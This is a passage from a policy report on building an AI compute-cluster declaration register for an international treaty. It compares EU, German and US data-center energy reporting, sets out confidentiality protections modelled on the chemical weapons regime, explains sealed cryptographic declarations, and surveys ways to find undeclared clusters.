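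The Commission is revising the scheme. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) describes a draft published in March, which would add a common rating for data centers, as the second step after the 2024 regulation. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the energy rating would depend on power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A site with a ratio of 1.15 or less would be in class A. Uptime Intelligence (2026) objects in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* that the rating ignores the efficiency of the IT equipment itself. Jones (2026) reports in *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint* that the EU proposed the rating scheme in September and is consulting on minimum performance standards until December 14.

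Officials would learn nothing about chips from the rating. Adding a question on chip models would probably require amending the directive, because a delegated regulation can only fill in details on subjects the directive already covers.

### Germany's lower threshold

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, in force since November 2023, covers smaller sites. Bitkom's *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024), a guide from the German digital industry association, puts the threshold at 300 kilowatts of rated connection power, excluding backup capacity. According to MyBusinessFuture's *EnEfG and AI Power*, operators must enter their sites in a national energy efficiency register and submit data by March 31 each year. That is about six weeks before the EU deadline.

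Two features of the German act would suit a compute law. The *Synopse Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), a side-by-side comparison of the act and a draft amendment, shows that the act's reporting section applies to operators of IT equipment as well as operators of data centers. A company with servers in someone else's building can therefore have reporting duties of its own. The act also requires data centers to tell each customer how much energy that customer uses. A compute law could require them to report the same figures to the national authority.

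But the German government is retreating toward the EU minimum. On June 24, the cabinet adopted an amendment that would raise the reporting threshold to 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity and considerably reduce the number of sites that report, according to cloudmagazin (2026). Bitkom (2026) welcomed the amendment but wished it had gone further. Environmental groups and the industry disagreed about it before a parliamentary hearing in October (Oder, 2026, *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*). On October 23, *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) still described the change as planned.

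If the amendment passes, sites will leave the German register for reasons related to efficiency and waste heat. A compute law that used the energy act to define who must declare would lose those sites too, even though no one had decided that their chips no longer mattered. The compute law should therefore copy the list of sites and set its own threshold.

Germany has a suitable office in the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, which supervises data centers under the energy act, licenses exports, and collects German companies' declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

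### American surveys and bills

The United States has no such register. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no binding energy standards apply specifically to the operation of private data centers, and that an agency needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes months, before it can collect information from them. National figures are therefore estimates. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of IT equipment and models how much electricity each device uses. Because this method requires data about the machines, a register of compute clusters might help energy statisticians more than their surveys would help a treaty body.

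The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics office, is trying to replace the estimates with data from operators. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each about at least one site. Answering was voluntary, but the agency planned to develop a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

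On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, to begin in 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover sites designed for at least one megawatt of IT equipment. The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents and estimates that each would need just under nine hours to complete the survey. Its notice does not specify whether they would be required to respond, and comments are open until January 26. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) adds that a data center could be a clearly separate area within a building or a campus whose buildings share power and cooling. Treaty drafters have yet to define a site and could borrow that wording.

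Congress has also approved a permitting bill and sent it to the president (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). According to 商傳媒, the bill would require the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of electric utilities.

Other proposals would go further, but they are still only bills. Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, reports that the bill would require the EIA to collect and publish the ownership, energy use and water use of existing and proposed data centers. Failing to report could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. Operators would also have to disclose any confidentiality agreements with public officials. The ownership data would help identify who owns the buildings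 for a compute register, but not necessarily who owns the chips.

The Barragán–Beyer bill on environmental reports is the only one of these written specifically for AI. Its 50-megawatt threshold applies to the peak load or rated capacity of a facility or a connected group of facilities, so an operator could not avoid it by splitting a site in two. Broadband Breakfast reports that there is a matching Senate bill and that mandatory reporting will be under active discussion when Democrats take over the House in January. Jones lists two more bills, with thresholds of 25 and 50 megawatts, that focus on electricity, water and pollution. Any of these bills that this Congress does not pass before it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

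*Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress for a mandatory Energy Information Administration (EIA) framework that breaks down each facility's energy consumption by component. With separate figures for IT equipment, a national authority would at least know how much power was available for chips.

### From kilowatts to chips

An eight-chip H100 server draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts. A site with 49 of these servers (392 H100s) and nothing else would draw up to about 499.8 kilowatts, just below the EU threshold of 500 kilowatts. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s corresponds to about 20 kilowatts.

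The table applies the same calculation to the other thresholds, assuming that all the power goes to H100 servers. Accounting for network equipment and storage would reduce every power-based figure somewhat, and accounting for cooling would reduce the German and Barragán–Beyer figures further, because those thresholds cover more than IT equipment. The last column shows how long the chips would take to reach the draft's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed.

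| Scheme | Threshold | Most H100s that could stay below it | Time to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 2 years |
| German act, as in force | 300 kilowatts, connection | 232 | 50 days |
| EU regulation | 500 kilowatts, installed IT | 392 | 30 days |
| Proposed EIA survey | 1 megawatt, IT design capacity | 784 | 15 days |
| Barragán–Beyer bill | 50 megawatts, peak load or capacity | About 39,000 | 7 hours |

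The EU threshold would work better in the early stages of a treaty than this comparison suggests. The MIRI schedule starts with clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, which states should register within ten days. A thousand H100s draw about 1,275 kilowatts, so if operators had filed correctly, the European database would already list nearly every civilian site that states need to find by then. The EIA survey would do almost as well. The Barragán–Beyer bill would miss even a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 13 megawatts.

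Smaller clusters fall below the power threshold, and lowering it would not solve the problem. Three H100 servers draw about 31 kilowatts, but so do a few racks of ordinary servers at a hospital or an insurance company. A threshold of 30 kilowatts would also cover many organizations that own no AI chips.

Even at large sites, power figures do not show which chips are installed. A bank's server hall with no AI chips could report the same 500 kilowatts of installed power as an AI company's hall with 392 H100s, or with enough B200s to equal roughly 640 H100s. Heavy, steady electricity use might suggest training, but many other industrial workloads also run around the clock.

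Newer chips also do more work per kilowatt, so a fixed power threshold misses more compute every year. B200s with the combined computing power of a thousand H100s draw only about 770 kilowatts, which is above the EU threshold but could fall below the proposed American one.

### Why yearly reports are too slow

Yearly filings are too infrequent to support the MIRI draft's 90-day updates. An EU data center that opens with 400 H100s on January 2, 2027, does not have to appear in the database until May 15, 2028, more than 16 months later. In that time, its chips could complete 16 training runs of the size the draft prohibits.

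Some clusters might never show up clearly in energy reports. The EU filing gives installed power as a weighted average if it changed during the year. Suppose a hall contains 600 kilowatts of ordinary servers all year, and a customer adds 400 kilowatts of H100 servers from October through December. The landlord would report 700 kilowatts, which looks like modest growth. But the extra servers would hold 312 H100s, enough to reach the training limit in under six weeks. The filing's figure for computing capacity is measured on December 31, so it would miss servers removed on December 30.

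The chip count needs its own form and its own deadlines, including notice before chips move. If the whole energy report became quarterly instead, operators would resent having to calculate everything four times a year, since most of its contents, such as annual water use and reused heat, change slowly.

### What to keep and what to add

The energy schemes are most useful for the parts of a declaration that describe the building and its operator. The right-hand column lists what a compute law would have to add to the EU system.

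| Part of the system | Available from EU energy reporting | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Site list | Civilian sites of 500 kilowatts or more | Smaller sites with AI chips; military sites |
| Identifiers | Site name and municipality code | Street address, hall and cage; a number for each cluster |
| Contacts | Owner and operator of the data center | Operator of each cluster |
| Definitions | Landlord, host and their customers | AI chip, covered cluster, common control |
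| Portal | Web form and automatic data transfer | Stronger security; filings at any time of year |
| Hardware | Installed power and server benchmark | Chip models, quantities and serial numbers |
| Connections | Traffic in and out of the building | Links between servers and to other clusters |

Reusing the EU scheme's definitions would save lawyers some work. Since 2024, operators have had to decide whether they run a colocation or a co-hosting data center. A compute law could give colocation operators the duties of a landlord and co-hosting operators those of a cloud provider. It would have to add a duty for colocation customers that own AI servers, since they have none under the EU scheme.

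On the day the law took effect, the authority could write to every operator on the list and ask whether its site contained AI chips and who ran them. Most would probably answer no, and the authority could then concentrate on the rest. This first mailing seems feasible even without a register, because the EIA identified the 196 companies in its pilots before any of them had to file.

Automatic data transfer would matter more for chips than for energy. Large operators already track replacement parts in their own software, which could send serial numbers directly to the portal. The EU database has a common interface for such transfers, but it was built for yearly totals and would need to be redesigned for lists of thousands of chips.

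### Using energy data for security

Companies could fairly object that they supplied these figures for energy policy, and that giving them to a security treaty's inspectors would break the terms on which governments collected them. The objection is strongest in the United States, where the EIA plans to run its survey under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. An agency that collects data under that act for statistical purposes only may not use a company's identifiable answers for anything else without consent, and an employee who knowingly discloses them commits a crime. The Commerce Department therefore could not simply ask the EIA for its list of respondents.

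Congress adopted such a strict rule in response to a 1991 opinion from the Justice Department's lawyers, who concluded that the EIA had to give company filings to the department's antitrust division, even though the agency had treated them as confidential. Statistical offices worried that companies would stop answering honestly, and in 2002 Congress passed the first version of the act. A data-center operator that expected its energy form to lead to an inspection might likewise understate its figures. Grid planners would then have worse data, and the treaty body would still lack a reliable count.

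EU law leaves more room for governments to reuse the filings. The regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep each site's filing confidential, and it expressly allows only one further use, which is of aggregated data for European statistics. But governments have access to the filings from their own territory, and the preamble mentions planning and decision-making by member states. A government might argue that this covers using the filings to send operators letters about a new law, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers passing the filings to an international organization.

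The objection is weak for information that is already public. The directive requires owners and operators to publish their names and the municipality of each site unless a trade secret is at stake. A national authority could compile a list of operators to contact from this information, without using confidential filings.

For everything else, the compute law should create its own duty to declare and apply it only to future filings. Operators could still use one portal for both energy reports and compute declarations. They would enter their name, address and contact person once, see which office would receive those details, and then complete separate energy and chip forms. Both forms would carry the same site number, but energy officials would keep the energy figures and the national authority would keep the serial numbers.

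The compute law could safely let the EIA or its European counterparts receive declared chip counts for their models of electricity demand. Statistical agencies often use administrative records, and the companies would know about the sharing when they filed. But a treaty body that wanted a site's energy figures to check a declaration would have to get them under the compute law, by asking the operator again or asking the utility that supplies the site.

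## Protecting commercially sensitive information

A register of AI clusters would be much more sensitive than the energy figures that European data centers already file. It would show where a country's AI chips are, who runs them and how many more are on the way. Companies that expect leaks have a reason to file late, vaguely or not at all.

### Who could misuse a declaration

Competitors, hostile states and criminals would each want different parts of a filing.

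| Item | Competitor | Hostile state | Thief or saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Estimates the company's costs and spare capacity | Estimates what the country can train | Picks the sites most worth robbing |
| Expansion plans | Bids first for the same power or chips | Forecasts the country's capacity | Learns when a delivery is due |
| Customer names | Makes those customers a better offer | Learns which firms and agencies depend on the site | Attacks a customer through its supplier |
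| Network layout | Copies an efficient design | Finds links to tap or cut | Finds the part whose failure stops the cluster |
| Exact location | Gains little | Gains a target for spies or missiles | Knows where to go |

Some of this information goes out of date quickly. A plan to install eight chips in March is worth little to a rival by April, but an address stays sensitive for as long as the building is in use. Expansion plans need special care while they are current, because a large order could move a listed company's share price and an official who knew about it in advance might trade the shares.

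Baker and colleagues worry most about the theft of models, data and code. A hardware declaration lists only chips, so it omits these most valuable secrets, but a thief could still use it to find out which building to break into.

### American rules for chemical companies

The American CWC Implementation Act protects "confidential business information". According to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the regulation now in force, this covers financial, pricing, personnel and research data, plant designs and operating methods, and anything that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a company uses or makes. Other trade secrets can qualify.

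BIS has listed the confidential fields on its forms, and companies do not have to mark them. On the forms for Schedule 2 chemicals, every field about production is confidential, but no field on the form that identifies the plant site is. To protect anything else, a company must point it out in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would probably harm its competitive position. During an inspection, the company must tell the American officials present what is confidential, and the officials may have irrelevant items covered or removed from view.

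A compute statute would need its own list of protected information. The chemical act's list does not mention quantities of equipment, so a chip count would probably be protected only if it qualified as a trade secret. The act also does not protect a plant's address, though another exemption might apply. For a cluster, the address may be the most dangerous detail to disclose. The compute statute should automatically protect the address, chips, connections and plans, and leave only the declarant's name unprotected.

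The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. The chemical statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, exempts confidential business information from such requests but requires the government to disclose it in four situations:

- The OPCW and other member states receive what the convention entitles them to.
- A congressional committee with jurisdiction receives it if the chair or the senior minority member asks in writing.
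- Other federal agencies receive it to enforce this act "or any other law", and it can be used in proceedings under those laws.
- The government may decide that publication is in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing if the company objects.

The enforcement exception is too broad for a compute register. It would let antitrust or tax officials use a filing that a company made for arms control. In the 1990s, statistical offices feared that this kind of sharing would lead people to answer dishonestly. Congress could limit the exception to breaches of the compute law and serious crimes.

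The simpler rule for nuclear reports, quoted in Counsel Stack's *Protection of confidentiality of information*, exempts everything reported under the Additional Protocol from freedom-of-information requests. If a compute law adopted this rule, officials would not have to sort harmless fields from harmful ones, and nobody could piece together a cluster's size from several harmless answers. But the public could not tell whether the office was doing its job, so the law should also require the office to publish national totals.

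An American official who knowingly leaks protected chemical data faces up to five years in prison, a fine and forfeiture of property. The penalty also applies to former officials and OPCW employees. The provision does not mention contractors, and a compute register might well run on a contractor's servers. That contractor could be a cloud provider that must file its own declarations and competes with other declarants. A compute statute should extend the penalty to contractors and keep the register off any declarant's cloud.

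Tanzman and Kellman found that some states required by law that business information be protected, but most left the matter to the agencies concerned. Companies would have more reason to trust a rule that only parliament could change.

### Confidentiality at the OPCW

Once a declaration reaches the OPCW in The Hague, international rules apply. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organization to request only the minimum information it needs. A state can designate what it supplies as confidential, and the OPCW handles it at one of three levels, based on the damage a leak could do (OPCW, 2017).

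| Level | Effect of a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial | Routine correspondence, general reports |
| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished production methods |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Site plans, detailed customer lists with quantities sold |

The state that files a declaration chooses its confidentiality level. The United States marks all facility information in its declarations "protected".

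A document's classification level determines how carefully people must handle it, but does not keep it from other governments. Under the annex, the OPCW routinely gives members' declarations to the other members, so that each can be confident that the others are complying. Even a "highly protected" declaration about a German plant is therefore available to the Russian government, which must protect it to the same standard. This has been tolerable for chemicals because few countries would gain much military advantage from a list of dye factories.

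Several of the annex's rules would suit compute clusters. The OPCW stores information, as far as it can, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Documents that inspectors need only during a visit can stay locked up on site, which would work well for a cluster's network diagrams. The OPCW also gives a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

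Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. In a serious case, the director-general can waive an employee's immunity so that a national court can try them. The organization is not liable for leaks by its staff, so an injured company would have to seek compensation from the leaker or from its own government.

Governments can take disputes over confidentiality breaches to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can agree in advance to accept a binding decision. Companies cannot bring cases. The commission held its 26th annual meeting in May 2024 (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). A compute treaty would do better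 to let companies complain through their national authority and to make its commission's findings on compensation binding.

### A leak and an attempted hack

The best-known OPCW breach involved an investigation in Syria, not a company's declaration. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that an inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing "highly protected" material on the suspected 2018 chemical attack in Douma, and that a second inspector had kept discussing such material with staff after leaving the organisation. The first inspector's assessment of the evidence appeared on a website in May 2019. Both men refused to cooperate with the investigators, who could not establish that either had put it there.

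One of the two, Brendan Whelan, challenged the OPCW's handling of the case at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international bodies. According to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), the tribunal agreed that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000, but did not rule on whether his claims about Douma were true. Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction against him.

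Unless it waives their immunity, the OPCW can only censure former employees who leak confidential information, refuse to rehire them or cut their financial entitlements. These sanctions would hardly deter an inspector of AI clusters if a large AI company offered them several times their salary. A compute treaty could bar inspectors from working for declarants for a year or two after they leave, and require every member state to make leaking a crime.

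The OPCW has also been a target for hackers. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers over an attempt to hack it, and the Dutch government made the case public that October, according to DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018). Russia dismissed the accusation. DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that the officers targeted the wi-fi network and that the head of Dutch military intelligence said the OPCW's security had held. Russia was a member of the convention and already had lawful access to other members' declarations. A compute treaty body would hold more valuable information and should expect its own members to try to hack it too.

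### Secrecy in the EU energy scheme

The confidentiality rule for the EU's data-center database keeps more information from the public than most environmental reporting rules do, and people dispute how much the data-center industry influenced it. A compute law would raise the same suspicion, because the companies asking for secrecy would be the ones being supervised. Officials could reduce that suspicion by stating what harm they expect from disclosing each protected field.

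Environmental law also limits how much the EU can keep secret. Under the Aarhus Convention of 1998 and the EU directive that applies it to member states, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. Authorities can refuse in order to protect commercial secrets, but they must weigh the public interest, and they cannot use this ground for information on emissions into the environment. A site's energy use is probably environmental information, but it is less clearly information on emissions, since most of the pollution comes from power stations elsewhere.

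A chip count has a much weaker connection to the environment, so a government could more easily defend keeping it secret. The directive also has a separate exception for public security and national defense, and the rule on emissions does not apply to that exception. A compute law should therefore justify keeping locations secret mainly by the risk of attack.

Energy figures can still reveal chip counts. Anyone who learned that a hall full of eight-chip B200 servers drew 10 megawatts could work out that it held at most about 5,700 chips. If courts opened the energy filings to the public, some of the information in the chip register would no longer be secret.

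### Deciding who sees what

Access could depend on what each reader has to check. The tiers below are a suggestion.

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| National authority | The whole filing |
| Treaty body | Locations, chip models, quantities, serial numbers and connections; no customer names |
| Other member states | National totals, the number of sites in each size band, and sealed entries for each site |
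| Public | National totals, a year late |

Reporting cluster sizes in bands, such as 1,001 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, would reveal little to competitors. But an owner who declared 1,001 could hide almost 9,000 more in the same band, and that hidden capacity could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 31 hours. Bands would therefore suit published figures, but the treaty body would need exact numbers for its own count.

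Combining sites into a regional total does not protect a company's figure if no other company contributes to that total. If two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Statistical offices commonly withhold totals with fewer than three contributors, and a national authority could merge small regions until each had at least three.

Delaying disclosure helps protect companies from competitors, who can learn little from a year-old chip count about what a company can offer now. But delay does not hide a building's location, and it would not satisfy another state that wanted to know whether a prohibited training run was under way.

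### Sealed declarations

A cryptographic commitment lets a company fix the contents of its declaration now and reveal them later. The company puts the declaration through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Nobody can practically work out the text from the fingerprint or find a different text with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a company has 24 B200 chips in Hall B. It writes "Hall B, 24 B200s", adds a long random password, and files only the fingerprint of the combined text. If an inspector later asks, the company hands over the text and the password, and the inspector recomputes the fingerprint. If the company claims that it declared 32 chips, the new fingerprint will not match the one on file. Without the password, anyone who had the fingerprint could work out the declaration by trying every possibility. A hundred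 chip models and quantities up to 100,000 give only ten million combinations, which a laptop could try in seconds.

Another type of commitment lets an outsider check a total without seeing the individual figures. In a simplified version, a company raises 2 to the power of its number of servers, multiplies the result by 3 raised to the power of a secret random number, and files the remainder after dividing by 23.

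- Company A has 3 servers and picks the random number 4. 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>4</sup> is 648, so it files 4.
- Company B has 5 servers and picks 2. 2<sup>5</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> is 288, so it files 12.
- The national authority reports a total of 8 servers, and 6 as the sum of the random numbers.

The treaty body multiplies the two filings (4 × 12 = 48), which leaves a remainder of 2. It then calculates 2<sup>8</sup> × 3<sup>6</sup>, or 186,624, which also leaves 2. The remainders match, so the total is consistent with the filings, and the treaty body has not learned how many servers either company has. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because a company could easily find a false answer that fits small ones.

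A cryptographic commitment proves only that a company has not changed its declaration. The company can commit to a false figure as easily as a true one, so someone still has to count the chips on site. Commitments also cannot reveal a cluster that nobody declared. A company might claim to have lost the password that opens its commitment, so the national authority should keep a copy, and the law should treat a commitment that the company cannot open as a missing declaration. Finally, if someone broke the underlying cryptography in ten years, every location it still protected would be exposed.

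### When the reader is a rival

Any state that can properly check declarations will learn where some of the other side's computing capacity is. If the United States and China both joined a compute treaty, each would want to verify the other's clusters while hiding the details of its own. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their plan, but accept them as better than a race to superintelligence. They also emphasize independent checks by the two countries, which would not consider a total from an international office sufficient.

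Rival states have disclosed the locations of sensitive sites to each other before. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missile silos under the 1991 START treaty. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. A compute treaty could include the same promise not to attack declared clusters, which would give owners some protection in return for disclosing their locations.

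Defenders of secrecy can answer that data centers, unlike missile silos, were not built to survive an attack. A few well-aimed strikes or cut cables could disable much of a country's AI capacity, and a promise not to attack may not hold once a war starts. A list of declared sites would also help spies choose which ones to infiltrate, even in peacetime.

How much a declaration reveals depends on the size of the site. A major power can probably find the largest clusters already, so declaring them reveals little. A university cluster of 24 chips is hard to find but too small to be worth attacking. Declarations reveal the most about sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips, which a rival might otherwise miss and which together could form a useful reserve.

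Sealed entries could reduce that loss. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme for nuclear disarmament in North Korea. North Korea would commit to a full list of sites at the start and reveal them in stages. For compute, each state could declare its largest clusters openly and seal the entries for the rest. A rival could then choose some sealed entries at random to be opened and inspected.

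Suppose a state seals 500 entries and the rival opens 25. If 50 of the entries are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 93 percent. If only five are false, it is about 23 percent, so one round would deter widespread cheating but could easily miss a few false entries. More rounds would improve the odds but reveal more sites. If the rival opened 25 new entries every 90 days, it would know half the sites in about two and a half years. If either country then left the treaty, the other would keep every address it had learned.

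## Finding operators who have not declared

A register, whether sealed or open, lists only declared clusters. The national authority has to look for the rest itself, and it should do so before considering penalties, because many operators who have not declared will not know that the law covers them. An undeclared cluster is more likely to belong to a university department that recently bought its third server than to a secret laboratory.

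Scher and colleagues rate how much different methods would help a government find clusters in its own country.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory declarations | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | No rating | No rating | No rating |
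| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements. The authors also relied on judgment in estimating that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. Finding smaller sites would require domestic legal powers.

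### Letters and voluntary filings

The cheapest check is to write to everyone who might own AI chips and ask whether they do. This can reveal a cluster of any size, but only if the owner reads the letter and answers honestly. A missing reply is hard to interpret, because the recipient may have no chips, have lost the letter or prefer not to answer. The law could require a signed reply even from those with nothing to declare, so an owner who wanted to hide a cluster would have to lie in writing.

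Chemical authorities put much of their effort into this kind of contact. The British authority deals with about 350 organizations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The authority collects figures on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity, and in 2024 it received 257 filings about amounts below the declaration thresholds and 80 about larger activities. Officials therefore already have a small user's address if it grows past a threshold. The report does not give the number of undeclared plants that officials found this way.

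An early list of declared sites can be incomplete, as India's list of chemical plants probably was. India's national authority, NACWC, counted 360 declarable plants making unscheduled organic chemicals in 2007, 509 in 2009 and 602 in 2023. The 41 percent rise between 2007 and 2009 seems too fast for new construction alone, so some of the added plants had probably been operating undeclared.

A compute authority could copy the British practice by asking anyone who buys even one eight-chip server to report it in a single line. It could also offer financial incentives. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments subsidize electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities, and buy broken chips. They expect such offers to work best for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which are also the hardest to find by other means.

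### Counting chips in and out

Sales records are the next cheapest source. Chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors know what they shipped and to whom. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes using makers' records and any government registries for a census of existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors track uranium and plutonium from one owner to the next. According to the paper, governments could build such a registry soon and could already analyze trade data.

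Sales records identify the owners of chips more reliably than the chips' locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data centers Epoch had identified held only 15 percent of the chips, though its search was limited to large sites. A national authority can close much of this gap by requiring owners to say where their chips are, which outside researchers cannot do.

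The authority can check its list by comparing the number of chips that should be in the country with the number that operators have declared. The figures below are invented, and all the chips are H100s. A country that makes chips would add its own production to the first line.

| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Imported since 2022 | 60,000 |
| Minus exports | 8,000 |
| Minus certified destruction | 1,000 |
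| Should be in the country | 51,000 |
| Minus declared chips | 45,500 |
| Remainder to explain | 5,500 |

Ordinary explanations account for most of the remainder of 5,500 chips. Suppose distributors and repair shops have 2,100 of them in stock. Under the MIRI draft, any warehouse with more than 16 should have filed a declaration, so officials would find some late declarations but no hidden training sites. Another 1,800 belong to 225 small firms and laboratories that have one eight-chip server each and need not declare. A further 700 have been sold, and the seller has closed its entry but the buyer has not yet opened one.

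That leaves 900 chips. If they were all in one place, they could reach the draft's training limit in about 13 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. They could equally belong to another hundred or so small laboratories, and the total alone doesn't show which is true. The 900 chips may not even exist, since a 2 percent error in the import figure would be 1,200 chips. Customs records are prone to such errors because they often describe AI servers only as computers, without giving the chip model.

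Serial numbers would make the check much more precise, because the authority could identify the 900 particular chips that are on one list but not the other and call the last known buyer of each. The typical error would be an unrecorded second-hand sale, which officials can trace from one owner to the next.

The calculation misses smuggled chips because they appear in neither the imports nor the declarations. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. To find these chips, they propose watching the black market and the repair trade and running undercover sales.

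### What chemical trade figures warn about

Members of the CWC already compare trade figures with one another, and the figures often disagree. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy arises when the exporting and importing countries' annual totals for a chemical differ by more than the declaration threshold, or when one country declares a trade above the threshold and the other declares nothing. In the declarations for 2019, 581 of 817 transfers above the threshold did not match. For 2023, OPCW (2025) counted 567 mismatches out of 807 transfers, or 70 percent, involving 89 countries.

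Many of these mismatches are presumably harmless, such as those that arise when a cargo leaves port in December and arrives in January. But an authority that investigated every one would have little time for anything else, and a real diversion could easily go unnoticed among them.

Countries report transfers of the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1, far more reliably. They must notify the OPCW of each transfer in advance, and both the sending and receiving countries had reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. The comparison is not quite fair, because 29 shipments are much easier to track than 807. Still, it supports requiring notice before each move of chips, as the MIRI draft does, over any system based on annual totals.

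### Power lines, permits and satellite images

Utilities have records of customers who have asked for large connections, and local governments have records of who has applied to build. Together with the energy registers, these records should reveal nearly every purpose-built site of 10 megawatts or more, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers of that size, few enough for officials to check every one in their own country.

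Most errors at this scale are false alarms, because smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. Sites that generate their own electricity can be missed, because they may not appear in a utility's records.

Smaller clusters are harder to identify from their electricity use. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about one megawatt, similar to a cold-storage warehouse. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much power. Permits stop being useful even before clusters get that small, because a company that installs servers in an existing building may not need one.

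Satellite images have the same limit. Large sites need cooling towers, which are conspicuous beside a small building, while a one-megawatt site can use the same rooftop equipment as a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program examined images of known data centers. It recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This is some evidence for the MIRI paper's judgment about sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their own figure rests on that single analysis. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If an owner is, they would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

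### Comparing one company's filing with another's

In shared buildings, software can match the filings of landlords, cloud providers and operators and flag any that have no counterpart. For example, if a landlord reports 40 cages with more than 20 kilowatts of contracted power and operators have declared clusters in 31 of them, the authority can write to the customers in the other nine.

Such a comparison can find a cluster of three or four servers. Most of the nine cages will probably hold ordinary computers, so false alarms are common, but they are easy to clear up. The comparison misses companies that run their own chips in their own buildings, because no landlord or provider files anything about them. The authority should therefore concentrate its sales-record checks on owner-occupied sites.

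### People who know about the cluster

Anyone who orders the servers, installs the cooling or keeps the machines running could report a cluster that the operator did not declare. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programs work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

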